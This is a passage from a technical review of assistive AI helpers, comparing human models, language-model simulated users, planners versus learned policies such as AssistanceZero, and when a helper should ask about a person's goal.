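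piKL lets the model recover from such mistakes by searching for actions that earn reward. It uses the same kind of tree search as AssistanceZero, with the imitation network's probabilities in place of the policy head's. The constant *c* in the search formula controls how closely the model sticks to what people usually do. With *c* at 10, the model finished 60% of the house in five minutes, well ahead of real people, and its cross-entropy rose to 2.28. With *c* at 50, it predicted slightly better but finished only 36%. Laidlaw and colleagues used 30, partly because it matched people's speed, so the close match in the table is not independent evidence that the model is realistic.

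The chosen model also predicts people less well when they have a helper (2.20) than when they are alone (1.98), yet in training it always stands in for a person with a helper.

### Testing a helper with a partner it hasn't met

A model that predicts people well can still be a poor one to train a helper with, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained an AssistanceZero helper with each of the eight human models and tested it with the others, for 100 episodes per pairing. Helpers trained with the piKL models generally did best, completing more of the house while saving the simulated person work. Those trained with the two reward-maximising models did worst. These two models finish nearly the whole house in five minutes and need little help, so their helpers probably had little chance to learn what a slower builder would need.

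The test somewhat favours the winners. Six of the eight models learned from the same five people, so a helper trained with one of them was tested mostly with models that learned from those same people. The later study with 16 real people included only an AssistanceZero helper trained with piKL, so it can show whether that helper is useful but not whether a different human model would have produced a better one.

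### Should the model assume that people are rational?

Inverse planning can work with very little data because it assumes that people choose efficient actions, whereas an imitation network would need recordings that cover enough apartments and goals to generalise. This is a reason to keep the assumption, even though the Minecraft results look like a strong case against it.

A model can also predict actions badly and still identify the right goal, because Bayes' rule depends only on how the probabilities compare across goals. Suppose a person takes an odd route to the cutlery drawer. A model of efficient behaviour might give this route a probability of one in 1,000 if they are setting a table and one in 100,000 if they are gathering snacks. The first probability gives a cross-entropy of 6.9 for that step, as bad as the AlphaZero model's average. But seeing the route still raises the odds of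 table setting over snacks by a factor of 100, which may be the right conclusion. Prediction errors matter more when a helper needs to know when the person will act, or when it trains with the model for millions of steps. The case for assuming rationality is therefore stronger for goal inference than for training partners.

Even in goal inference, the assumption fails if people's mistakes are systematic. The models of limited planning described earlier deal with some of these mistakes by modelling them. Other apparent mistakes are preferences that the designer left out. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from Overcooked in which tomato soup takes many more moves than onion soup, but the person dislikes onions and cooks only with tomatoes. A helper trained with a group of partners that all maximise the score has never trained with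 a partner who does this, and it spoils the tomato soup. The group has to include partners who want something else, because adding more that maximise the score wouldn't help.

People also change during a task, while most human models are fixed. Adding memory helps a little. In Minecraft, removing the imitation network's memory raised its cross-entropy from 1.89 to 2.13, and Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that the memory lets one model represent builders of different skill. But the people in their recordings had adapted to an expert human helper. A person may react differently to an AI helper that builds a wall in the wrong place, and a model trained without examples of this can't reliably predict the reaction.

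### Language models in the person's place

Language models, which have learned from a huge amount of human writing, can play the person without new recordings of people, but they may not do so realistically. Most of the evidence comes from conversations, where researchers often ask a general-purpose model to act as the user. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that language models decide in a consistent, rational way that differs from how people decide. Training a helper with one can therefore reintroduce the assumption that people are rational.

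*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight. The same AI agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. Simulated customers tended to give every detail at the start and stay polite when the agent made mistakes, while real customers left things out and complained. When the researchers told one model to behave more like the people in their study, some of its behavior became more realistic, but it matched them less well overall.

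Newer models seem to make the task even easier when they play the user. In *MIMESIS* (2026), Phan, Huynh and colleagues report that an agent based on GPT-5.5 succeeded 82% to 84% of the time with leading models as users, compared with 63.6% with real people. Zhou and colleagues measured the same 63.6% with an older agent, so if the figure comes from their study, some of the increase may be due to the better agent.

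The errors go in both directions, so subtracting a fixed amount from the scores wouldn't correct them. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated shoppers made an agent look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones. The simulated shoppers were also a worse substitute for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English than for other groups.

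Simulated users also vary less than people do. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) grouped conversations by how the user behaved and compared the mix of behaviours in real and simulated users. On coding tasks, two sets of real users differed by 0.03 on a scale where 0 means an identical mix, while the best of 24 simulated users differed from real ones by 0.25. Larger models weren't reliably better, but combining two that behaved differently gave a more realistic mix than either alone.

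Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, ran an experiment similar to the Overcooked one, but with chatbots. They trained copies of one small assistant by reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user, and asked 283 people which assistant they preferred. Training with a language model told to act as a user barely helped, as people preferred the resulting assistant to the untrained one only 51% of the time. The figure rose to 58% when the same language model had first been trained on real users' messages.

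Using a larger model as the simulated user helped only if that model was trained on real messages. In automated tests, the choice of simulated user made the biggest difference in creative writing and no significant difference in maths or coding, where success depends less on working out what the user wants.

Phan and colleagues trained a simulated user on human conversations and on 13 awkward habits found in those conversations, such as changing the requirements partway through. Agents trained with it did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user when both were tested with nine unfamiliar simulated users. It is less certain whether this would hold with people. Suh and colleagues found that tests with unfamiliar simulated users gave the same broad result as their study with people, and they recommend such tests as a practical substitute. Zhou and colleagues accept them as a way to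 compare many agents cheaply, but want a smaller set of trials with people before drawing conclusions about real users. Their caution seems right, because simulated users built from similar language models can all be wrong in the same way.

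## Which helps more, a planner or a learned policy?

In simulated homes, helpers with a planner have usually done better than fully learned ones. In Minecraft, the best helper was a learned policy, but it had learned from a planner. The learned helpers that did badly failed for different reasons. The fully learned helper in Watch-And-Help had a goal to work towards but couldn't reliably put a plate on a table. In Minecraft, plain reinforcement learning produced policies that could build a house from a plan but couldn't work out which house someone else wanted.

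### Three helpers in the same homes

Puig and colleagues tested their Watch-And-Help helpers on the same 100 tasks, five times each. When the helpers inferred goals from the demonstration, the hierarchical planner did best. The Hybrid, which learns to choose subgoals but leaves individual actions to a planner, also helped. The fully learned helper did no better than one that took random actions.

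The Hybrid chooses subgoals with the same learned policy, so the fully learned helper's main weakness was its trouble putting objects in the right place. A helper that carries a plate around without putting it down saves the person no work, and may even make them look for another plate.

The planner and the Hybrid carry out their subgoals in the same way, so the planner's lead has to come from how each one chooses them. Some of that lead may be a side effect of how Puig and colleagues connected the parts. The planner picks a particular plate and can prefer a nearby one. The Hybrid's policy picks only a type of object and a type of place, and the program then chooses a matching object at random. If one plate is three metres away and another is 12, choosing at random adds an average of 4.5 steps, at one metre per step.

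The Hybrid also needs a lot of training, whereas the planner can start work in a new apartment straight away. The commands that Puig and colleagues published with their code train the Hybrid in two stages of 100,000 episodes each. The helper can teleport in the first stage but has to walk in the second. With ten copies of the simulator each running at ten actions per second, a stage would take almost three days if every episode lasted the full 250 steps.

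### Conditions that suited the planner

Every helper in these tests received the simulator's description of the objects in view, and the planner also had an accurate account of what each action requires and changes. A helper in a real kitchen would have to work from camera images, and a planner that mistook bowls for plates would set the table with bowls. A learned policy can train directly on images, which might make it more tolerant of such errors. Puig and colleagues didn't test this, because their learned helpers used the same symbolic descriptions as the planner.

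The simulated person used the same planner as the helper, which might have made the two coordinate unusually well or badly.

A study with real people, who don't use the helper's planner, is the best check on whether the shared planner produced the ranking in simulation. Six people first did 30 of the tasks alone, two people per task, to set a baseline. Then 12 people did the same tasks with a helper, in 90 trials. The program paired them at random with the planner, the Hybrid or a planner pursuing a random goal. The three helpers ranked in the same order as in simulation, so the shared planner probably didn't produce the ranking. People's ratings of the helpers also agreed with the objective scores.

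The study doesn't show how well people would work with a fully learned helper, because Puig and colleagues didn't include one. Each participant did only seven or eight trials. The planner's scores with real people did not differ significantly from its scores with the simulated person (p = 0.10), but with 30 tasks per helper, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

The planner also had good information about the goal, inferred from a complete demonstration. In Cao and colleagues' Smart Help tests, the helper had to infer the goal during the task, and the learned helper did better than tree search except when tree search knew the true goal. A planner that accepts a single goal pursues it just as efficiently when that goal is wrong. Puig and colleagues' second test set, where goals mix two activities and were inferred much less accurately, would have been a good test of whether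 a learned policy copes better, but they ran only the planner on it.

### Minecraft: plain reinforcement learning against AssistanceZero

Laidlaw and colleagues compared helpers over 1,000 episodes in their Minecraft game, using houses that were not in the training set. A network that imitated human builders played the person. The person's actions in this table are the blocks they placed or broke:

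| Helper | House completed | Person's actions | Share built by helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| The same, rewarded only for its own blocks | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| The same, with an extra signal for choosing the right block type | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
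| AssistanceZero without search in the test | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

AssistanceZero reduced the person's actions by 21%, and the pair finished more of the house. The best PPO helper reduced the person's actions by less than 5%, even with a reward that Laidlaw and colleagues consider unsafe.

PPO may have failed because it never learned to use evidence from a series of moves. A helper needs memory to combine this evidence, but PPO did slightly better without memory. A network without memory can still learn something about the house, because the game shows it who last placed or broke each block.

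Small differences between the PPO helpers mean little. Laidlaw and colleagues also report a longer series of 21 PPO variants, only two of which built more than 1% of the house. One variant scored 0.0% in that series, although apparently the same settings scored 3.5% in the main comparison. Variation of that size could not close a gap of 20 percentage points.

AssistanceZero trained for about 8.2 million steps, compared with 4.9 million for PPO, and ran 100 simulations to choose each action, so the experiment can't separate the effect of this search from that of the longer training. AssistanceZero also learned to predict the true house, but that training signal alone is unlikely to explain its success, because PPO received the same signal and still wasn't a useful helper.

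### What the search contributes

In the test, AssistanceZero did just as well without search as with 20 simulations per action, which is about as many as an older gaming graphics card could complete in real time. Twenty simulations can explore very little of a game with thousands of possible actions, and the policy had already learned from searches five times as large. A deeper search might still help the trained assistant with a building unlike those in training, where its policy is a poor guide.

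The Minecraft results therefore compare ways of training a policy. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test a household-style planner. The CLIPS planner couldn't run in Minecraft because it considers every possible goal in turn. A planner like NOPA's, which works with a small sample of goals, might be able to, but it would need a way to generate plausible houses.

### Imitation, and a study with people

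Laidlaw and colleagues also compared AssistanceZero with their two imitation-trained helpers, the autocomplete helper and the one that copied an expert. This time the piKL model simulated the person. Alone, it placed or broke an average of 245 blocks. The autocomplete helper reduced this to 240, and the helper that copied an expert reduced it to 241. AssistanceZero, which was trained with the same piKL model, reduced it to 179 and built 26% of the house. The house was about 90% complete in every case, so the reductions didn't come from stopping early.

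In the study with 16 people, each participant built a different house and wasn't told which helper they had. On average, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the helper trained to imitate an expert and 4.0 for an expert human player. The margins of error were between 0.3 and 0.5 points, so AssistanceZero clearly outscored the imitation-trained helper. Its average rating was about 60% of the way from that helper's to the human expert's.

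People also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections, but said the imitation-trained helper was no help at all. The study is good evidence that AssistanceZero works with people who were not involved in its training. It is weaker evidence against imitation, because the imitation-trained helper had so little expert help to copy.

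### Several weeks in the same household

A 2026 comparison, *Robots That Take Initiative*, covers a longer period and includes a language model. It simulates several weeks in three households where a robot tries to move objects to where the person will want them. Two of the helpers, SLaTe-PRO and STREAK, are learned predictors that forecast which objects the person will move in the next minutes or hours and move them first. Like the autocomplete helper in Minecraft, they are built on the assumption that the most helpful action is the one the person was about to take.

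The paper's own helper, GAP, has separate parts for inferring goals and choosing actions:

1. A language model, gpt-4o-mini, sorts the records of past days into goals, such as having cereal for breakfast.
2. For each goal, GAP learns which objects the person usually moves, in what order and when.
3. A particle filter estimates the current goal, and a trained network predicts the goals likely to come next.
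4. A planner proposes moves towards these goals. It leaves out moves that depend on an unfinished step or would come too early, and it favours the kinds of move that this person has accepted before.

For comparison, a helper with no separate parts uses the same language model, gpt-4o-mini, to predict the person's next moves directly from up to 14 days of records.

Each helper worked with two simulated people. One follows a recorded routine and skips any move the robot has already made. The other uses a language model to decide whether to accept the robot's unexpected moves, undo them or take the object somewhere else. If the robot leaves a cereal bowl on the counter when the person usually eats at the dining table, the scripted person carries the bowl to the table at the usual time. The responsive person might make the cereal at the counter instead.

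The main score is the number of moves the robot saves the person, minus the moves the person makes to undo its work, as a percentage of the moves the person would normally make. If someone would normally make 100 moves, and the robot makes 30 of them but the person makes 12 moves to undo other things it did, the net saving is 18%. The paper separately counts disrupted moves, where the person still makes the move but has to fetch the object from an unexpected place.

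| Helper | Net saving, scripted person | Disrupted moves, scripted person | Net saving, responsive person | Disrupted moves, responsive person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 16.6% | 11.8% | 2.1% | 18.1% |
| STREAK | 20.3% | 48.3% | −159.9% | 10.6% |
| Plain language model | 19.5% | 25.2% | −174.5% | 62.1% |
| GAP | 30.8% | 10.1% | 17.7% | 11.7% |
| Oracle that knows the person's next moves | 51.3% | 8.8% | 44.4% | 8.2% |

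A net saving of −160% means that someone who would have made 100 moves alone made 260 with the robot. The scripted person never undoes the robot's work, so a robot that moves too many things can still get a good score, as STREAK did with 20.3%. If the person needed half an extra action for each disrupted move, STREAK would cause a net loss of about 4%, while GAP would still save about 26%.

Both learned predictors scored well on recordings, with F1 scores of 0.63 for SLaTe-PRO and 0.68 for STREAK, but with the responsive person these fell to 0.22 and 0.002. Recordings don't include what happens after the robot makes a mistake. In the simulation, a misplaced object creates a situation that was rare in the predictor's training data, so another mistake becomes more likely. The helpers also retrain every five days on records that include their own mistakes. Leaving rejected moves out of these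 records reduced net savings by 14.3 percentage points with the scripted person, perhaps because the training data then looked even less like the home the robot was working in.

GAP's lead can't all be due to planning, because GAP also learns from rejection in ways that the other helpers don't. If the person undoes a move, for example, GAP avoids repeating it for a while that day. The paper doesn't report how well GAP works without this feature. The comparison with the plain language model shows that GAP's additional structure helps, since both use gpt-4o-mini. But that model dates from 2024, so its failure is weak evidence of what current language models could do alone. The study also involved no real people, and gpt-4o-mini decided which moves the responsive person would undo.

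### What each design needs

These experiments cover four designs. In the table, the figures for the planner and the goal-conditioned policy come from Watch-And-Help, and those for the other two come from Minecraft.

| | Planner | Goal-conditioned policy | End-to-end policy (PPO) | Search-trained policy (AssistanceZero) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Needed for every decision | Simulator for training | Simulator for training | Simulator for training, and later if search stays on |
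| Training data | None for the planner itself | 126,000 episodes for the low-level skills alone | 4.9 million steps | 8.2 million steps, with the true goal for each |
| Human model | Predicts what the person will do, in planners that coordinate | Simulated partner for learning to work together | Simulated partner throughout training | Simulated partner, plus a learned prediction of its actions |
| Cost per decision | A new search, about 0.05 seconds | One pass through each network | One pass through a network | One pass, or 20 simulations with search |
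| Uncertainty about the goal | Ignored by simple planners, weighed by those in NOPA and CLIPS | Ignored if training always used the true goal | Has to be learned from reward | Probabilities for every block |
| What a developer can inspect | Goal, subgoal and plan | Goal and subgoal | Actions only | Predicted goal and predicted human actions |
| Typical failure | Pursues a wrong goal efficiently | Chooses a sensible subgoal but can't carry it out | Learns to do almost nothing | Adapts to a training partner unlike real people |

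A planner is easier to update than a learned policy. If the household buys a dishwasher, a developer can add what it does to the planner's world model, and the next plan can use it. A policy that has never seen a dishwasher may need more training. But inferring the goal for a planner can take far more computation than searching for a plan, depending on the model used for inference. In Zhang and colleagues' household tests, the small model MindZero used less than a fifth of the computation of the large model Qwen3-235B-A22B.

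A developer can also trace a mistake more easily in a planner than in an end-to-end policy. If a planner puts the plates on the wrong table, the developer can check whether it had the wrong goal or planned badly for the right one. An end-to-end policy has no separate goal to check. AssistanceZero is in between. While its search is on, its prediction of the house affects which blocks it places, so a wrong prediction can explain a wrong block. With the search off, the policy chooses actions without using that prediction, so the helper could predict a stone wall and still build a wooden one. The prediction is then a less reliable guide to the cause of a mistake.

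## What should a helper do when it may have the goal wrong?

A capable planner with the wrong goal can do more harm than a clumsy one. When Puig and colleagues gave their planner a random goal, they saw conflicts in 40% of episodes. The rate rose to 65% when the person was putting away groceries or preparing a meal. Conflicts are probably most common in these activities because both involve the same food. All seven foods in the groceries goals, such as apples and juice, can also be part of a meal, but groceries go in the fridge and a meal goes on the dinner table.

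Real people worked around these conflicts, but the helper itself never backed down, because it had fixed its goal before the task began.

A helper's guesses are normally better than random, so the test on goals that mix two activities is a fairer measure of the danger. The recogniser's precision fell to 0.68 and its recall to 0.64, so about a third of what it inferred was wrong and it missed more than a third of the true goal. Puig and colleagues think it had learned the combinations in its training data too closely. The average speedup in this test was 0.21, but the simulated person's success rate fell from 95.4% to 88.6%, so failures more than doubled.

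Both results can hold because the two kinds of error have different effects. If the helper misses a predicate, the person does that part without help. If it adds a false one, it may keep taking away an object that the person needs. As a result, most tasks go faster but a few never finish. Suppose every task takes the person 100 steps alone. With the helper, 89 tasks out of 100 take 76 steps, a speedup of 0.32 each, and the other 11 are still unfinished at the 250-step limit, a speedup of −0.6 each. The average speedup is still about 0.2.

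### What the alternatives cost

Suppose a helper has a plate and the person is equally likely to want it on either of two tables. Delivering it to the correct table saves the person 14 steps and delivering it to the wrong one adds 6, so choosing a table now saves 4 steps on average.

The helper could wait. If the person's movements reveal the goal within two steps, and each step of delay reduces the saving by one, waiting saves 12. If the person leaves to answer the door, waiting achieves nothing. Zhang and colleagues describe the same dilemma in the block game Construction, where late help is of little use and early help with the wrong goal can do a lot of harm.

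An action that serves both goals, like NOPA's handovers, avoids the risk of guessing wrong but usually saves less than a correct placement. If handing over the plate saves 9 steps for either table, it is better than choosing a table at even odds. Sometimes no action serves both goals, as when a pasta sauce has to be either red or white.

A wrong guess does less harm if the helper can undo it. If the helper notices its error and moves the plate itself, the person loses only 2 steps, and choosing a table now is worth 6 steps. But some mistakes can't be undone, such as adding tomatoes to a sauce.

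Puig and colleagues also call for helpers that learn from corrections, since a person who moves a plate back is showing that the helper has the wrong goal. Suppose six plates all go on the same table. A helper that picks a table and never learns saves an average of 24 steps. If it learns from what happens to the first plate, it saves 4 steps on that plate and 14 on each of the other five, or 74 in total. Asking a question at the start that takes 3 steps would raise this only to 81. A helper that learns from corrections therefore gets most of the benefit of asking, as long as its first mistake wastes few steps.

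### When a question is worth asking

With a single plate, the case for asking is stronger. If a question takes 3 steps and identifies the right table, asking saves 14 − 3 = 11 steps, compared with an average of 4 for guessing when the two tables are equally likely. If the likelier table has probability *p*, guessing saves an average of 14*p* − 6(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 6 steps. Guessing saves more than asking when *p* is above 0.85, so a helper that is 90% sure should act without asking.

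In general, asking is better than acting on the likeliest goal when

$$(1-p)\,(G + L) > c$$

where *G* is what correct help saves, *L* is what wrong help costs and *c* is the cost of the question. The more harmful a mistake is, the surer the helper should be before it acts. If the wrong choice cost 40 steps instead of 6, the helper should ask unless it was more than 94% sure.

The formula assumes that people always answer correctly. If they answered wrongly one time in ten, asking would save only 9 steps, and acting would be better above a probability of 0.75. At even odds, asking would then be no better than the handover.

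### Why the expected-cost rule never leads to a question

The expected-cost rule in CLIPS assumes that the helper will know the goal after the next step. On that assumption, waiting one step saves 14 − 1 = 13 steps and asking saves 11, whichever table the person wants. Waiting is therefore also better on average, so the helper never asks. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) makes the general point that planners of this kind have no reason to gather information, because their calculations assume either that it will arrive anyway or that it never will.

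Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a later version of CLIPS should plan over its own future beliefs. For a question, the calculation would be:

$$V(\text{ask}) = -c + \sum_{o} P(o)\,\max_a \sum_g P(g \mid o)\; U(a, g)$$

Here *o* is a possible answer and *U*(*a*, *g*) is the number of steps that action *a* saves if the goal is *g*. For each answer, the helper works out what it would then believe and which action would be best. In the example, the best action after either answer saves 14 steps, so asking is worth 11 steps.

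The same formula works for waiting, with the person's next move in place of the answer. If that move would reveal nothing, the helper will still be at even odds afterwards, so waiting is worth 4 − 1 = 3 steps, not the 13 assumed in the expected-cost rule. Looking further ahead takes a lot of computation because the helper has to repeat this calculation for every sequence of actions and answers.

A helper can sometimes act in ways that reveal a person's goal without either of them speaking. The method in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) steers towards situations in which people with different goals would do different things next. In the kitchen, a helper might hand over the last fork, so that the person has nothing left to collect and must walk to one of the tables. The method must be given a description of how people pursue each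 goal, and it assumes that the goal stays the same.

Javdani and colleagues' shared robot arm did not need to ask questions because the user's joystick input kept providing evidence about the goal. The researchers also expected people to find questions frustrating. They acknowledge that the expected-cost rule performs poorly when a helper has to seek out information. For example, someone stirring a pot may give no clue about the sauce for ten minutes, so a helper may need to ask.

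### A cooking helper that asks

BALI, the cooking helper from late 2025, weighs its uncertainty against the cost of interrupting. Ghose and colleagues set this cost, *C*(*t*), high just after a question and let it fall steadily to a minimum. BALI asks when

$$H > C(t)\,\log n$$

where *H* is the entropy of its belief and *n* is the number of dishes it considers possible. Since log *n* is the highest entropy that *n* dishes can have, the rule compares the interruption cost with uncertainty as a share of its maximum. In the earlier kitchen scene, this share is 0.80 after the person takes a fork and about 0.52 after they walk to the kitchen table. With a cost of 0.6, BALI would ask at the first point but not at the second. It then picks the question that should reduce the entropy most. "Warm or chilled?" is a good one if the candidates are oatmeal and a parfait.

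This rule measures how unsure the helper is, but not whether an answer would change what the helper does next. The helper could ask which table to set even when its next job is to fetch plates either way.

When BALI asked questions, it ranked the right dish first 75.2% of the time with a small language model and 78.9% with a larger one, up from 57.5% without questions. Unnecessary steps fell from 4.90 per meal to 4.10 with the small model and 3.12 with the larger one. BALI asked about two questions per meal, so each question removed less than one unnecessary step on average. Ghose and colleagues' count of mistakes doesn't include the interruptions. If answering a question takes as much effort as a cooking step, the questions weren't worth asking in this test.

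A version of BALI with the full list of recipes and stored ways of cooking each one gained even less from asking questions. Questions raised its accuracy from 68% to 95% but removed only 0.12 unnecessary steps per meal, because it had already been choosing useful steps without knowing the dish and making almost no mistakes.

The simulated cooks never made a mistake or changed their minds. Ghose and colleagues also ran three trials with members of their research group, in which the robot took 12 to 14 seconds to decide on each step. In one trial, the robot asked whether the participant would use a pan or a bowl. The participant said "the bowl", and the robot helped with a salad, but it still poured in oil that the participant hadn't wanted.

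### Asking about the world instead of the goal

Two partners who agree on the goal may still not know where the cupcakes are or what the other is about to do. Seo, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *From Assumptions to Actions*, built a planner called PCE for this situation. It has three stages:

1. A language model suggests an action and explains its reasoning.
2. A second stage picks out the assumptions in that reasoning, such as "the bread is in the kitchen", and arranges them in a tree of true-or-false branches, each ending in an action.
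3. A third stage multiplies the likelihood of each branch by the benefit of its action, then subtracts a cost based on walking distance or message length.

PCE therefore weighs sending a message directly against going to look. On ten household tasks with GPT-4o mini, PCE averaged 42.8 steps and 1.7 messages. Four systems that rely more on conversation took 46.8 to 64.0 steps and sent 6 to 10 messages. A version of PCE that never sent messages took 45.4 steps, so selective messaging saved about 6% of the steps.

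Seo and colleagues also had 12 people work with three versions of the helper. The tasks took an average of 72.4 steps with selective messages, 75.7 with none and 114.3 when the helper had to send a message before every physical action. The third version is an extreme case, and the gap between the first two is small. Selective messages had a clearer benefit in people's ratings. Participants trusted the silent helper significantly less, and some said they couldn't tell what it was doing.

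PCE is less suited to uncertainty about the goal, because it scores each branch separately and takes the action from the best one. Suppose each of two tables has a 0.47 likelihood of being the right one, putting a plate on the right table is worth 1, and a handover is worth 0.6 whichever table is right. Ignoring costs, the placement scores 0.47 and the handover 0.28 in each branch, so PCE would choose to put the plate on one of the tables. Adding the handover's scores from both branches gives 0.56, which makes it the better choice.

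### Letting the helper decide what it doesn't know

BALI tracks possible dishes, and NOPA tracks possible sets of goal predicates. BeliefAct, which Li, Weng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Grounded in Imagination*, uses a language model to decide what it needs to find out. The model writes questions, such as which foods belong to the intended meal, and gives each possible answer a probability. Instead of asking a person, it notes an action that would test each answer and what it should observe if that answer is right. After each action, it compares the result with this prediction and revises its questions and answers.

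Li and colleagues tested it on DUET-Bench, a set of 240 simulated household episodes covering eight tasks. Two tasks hide part of the goal. In one, the robot must divide foods into two groups after seeing one example of each, and in the other it must collect food for a meal that nobody has named. The remaining tasks hide where things are or how an unseen housemate moves them. All the methods in this table used Gemini 3.8 Flash, and a round is one action:

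| Method | Finished within 60 rounds | Finished within 200 rounds | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeliefAct | 75.0% | 86.7% | 61.4 |
| No explicit belief | 67.5% | 84.6% | 66.5 |
| Probabilities for object locations only | 67.1% | 85.4% | 67.5 |
| Language-model hypotheses with a classical planner | 67.1% | 84.6% | 65.3 |
| PCE | 65.0% | 82.5% | 71.7 |

BeliefAct mainly saved time. Choosing its own questions helped most in the four tasks with an unseen housemate or other outside changes, where it averaged 44.1 rounds, compared with 52.7 with fixed questions. But its advantage over having no explicit belief almost disappeared with a stronger model, GPT-6.1 Terra. With that model, BeliefAct finished 87.9% of episodes in an average of 56.1 rounds, compared with 87.1% in 55.5 rounds without an explicit belief. A strong model may be able to keep track of these unknowns without a structured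 record.

Tracking uncertainty also helps only if decisions depend on it. Ten of BeliefAct's 32 failures came from declaring a task finished too early, which it couldn't undo. All ten were in a task where one of three storage places kept losing items. In nine of them, BeliefAct gave none of the three places a probability above 0.5 when it declared the task finished.

### When the true goal is not on the list

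The methods described so far work best when the true goal is among those the helper considers. If it isn't, more evidence can make the helper more confident in a wrong goal. Bayes' rule compares the goals being considered only with each other, so their probabilities add up to one even if they all explain the person's actions badly.

Suppose the person in the kitchen is packing a picnic, but the helper's list of goals contains only the two tables and snacks. The person makes three moves that suit none of them. Each move is two steps worse than the alternative for setting the kitchen table and four steps worse for either of the other goals. With β = 1, as in the earlier example, each move has a probability of 0.12 if the goal is the kitchen table and 0.02 if it is either of the others. After three moves, the helper gives the kitchen table a probability of 0.99. By the arithmetic above, it should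 act without asking, even though someone setting that table would make those three moves less than 0.2% of the time.

BeliefAct can add new answers as it goes, but it was often overconfident too. In the food-sorting task, after it had seen relevant evidence, 56.5% of the answers it gave a probability of at least 0.8 were wrong. None of the answers it rated that highly were wrong when it had to work out which storage place was losing items, a question with only three possible answers. Li and colleagues trace some of the failures on tasks with hidden rules to the true rule never entering the list of possible answers.

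In one episode, BeliefAct recovered from a wrong guess about the goal. It was 95% sure that it had to separate baked foods from the rest, and it predicted that its last placement would complete the task. When the task didn't end, it considered whether the goal was to separate cooked dishes from cold snacks, and swapped a sugar cookie with some fried chicken. That was right, and it finished in 24 rounds, while the four other methods used all 200 without finishing. However, this recovery depended on the simulator ending the task when the foods were in the right places. In a home, a helper might get no signal that it had the goal wrong, or only see that the person was annoyed.

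### Noticing that no goal fits

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) argue in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* that tracking uncertainty over a list of objectives isn't enough, because all of them may be wrong. They propose that the robot also infer β, which measures how efficiently the person seems to act under a given objective. If β is low for every objective, the robot can conclude that it doesn't understand what the person wants.

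In the picnic example, suppose the helper starts out thinking that β is equally likely to be 1 or 0. At β = 0 the person's moves are random with respect to the listed goals, so this option works like "none of the above":

| Goal | Belief with β fixed at 1 | Belief when β may be 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Set the kitchen table | 0.99 | 0.34 |
| Set the coffee table | <0.01 | 0.33 |
| Gather snacks | <0.01 | 0.33 |

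The helper is now more than 99% sure that β is 0. It still knows almost nothing about which goal is right, but it has learned that the goals on its list probably don't explain the person's moves. But when the true goal is on the list, the helper learns more slowly if it also has to estimate β. If each of the three moves had saved two steps for the kitchen table, added two for the coffee table and made no difference for snacks, the probability of the kitchen table would have been 0.84 with β fixed and 0.68 with β estimated.

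Bobu and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a robot arm carrying a cup. The robot considered three things a person might care about: efficient movement, keeping the cup close to the table and keeping it away from a laptop. When a simulated demonstration kept the cup away from the person's body, which wasn't on the list, the robot's belief spread almost evenly over the possible objectives and concentrated on the lowest values of β.

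Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working with a person should stop and ask for clarification when it may have the goal wrong. The question has to be open to help, because someone packing a picnic can't usefully answer "Kitchen table or coffee table?" They also suggest that a robot doing a task close to a person could ignore a correction it can't explain and carry on, so that it doesn't learn the wrong lesson. An earlier paper from the same group, *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), found in a study with people that learning cautiously from such corrections reduced unintended changes to the robot's objective. But a person who pushes a robot arm away wants it to move, and a robot that ignores the push keeps doing what they were trying to stop.

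The method can't reliably distinguish a goal missing from its list from a clumsy person, since both lower β. It can also fail to detect a missing goal if a wrong one explains the person's actions fairly well. Bobu and colleagues point out that this becomes more likely as the robot considers a richer set of objectives. A longer list therefore leaves out fewer true goals, but makes the remaining omissions harder to notice.

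A helper can also keep renewing its list of possible goals instead of starting with a longer one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues did this in their word-guessing task. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a robot arm that a person steers. A language model regularly proposes new goals that suit the situation, so it might propose "clean the plate" after the arm picks up a sponge. The person's steering then raises or lowers the probability of each goal. Unlike NOPA's network, the language model also receives a list of completed and rejected goals.

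If the person's steering matches none of the proposed goals, the robot stops assisting and returns full control. In a study with 12 people, this system reduced steering time and improved satisfaction compared with earlier methods. Returning control is safe here because the person is already holding the joystick and loses only the assistance. A household helper that works on its own cannot hand back control as easily. If it stops after carrying half the plates to the wrong table, the person has to move them.

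## Can a helper do without inferring the goal?

A helper that infers a person's goal may act on the wrong one. To avoid this, some researchers have built helpers that don't infer a goal and instead try to give the person more control over what happens next, whatever the person's goal is. They usually measure this control as *empowerment*, which is high when the person's different actions reliably lead to different results.

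*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes a person trying to get down a hallway blocked by heavy objects. A robot could carry the person, or it could move the objects so the person can walk, which helps wherever the person is going.

### Measuring influence

Empowerment is the largest possible *mutual information* between what the person does and what happens later:

$$\text{empowerment}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(a; s' \mid s), \qquad I(a; s' \mid s) = H(s' \mid s) - H(s' \mid a, s)$$

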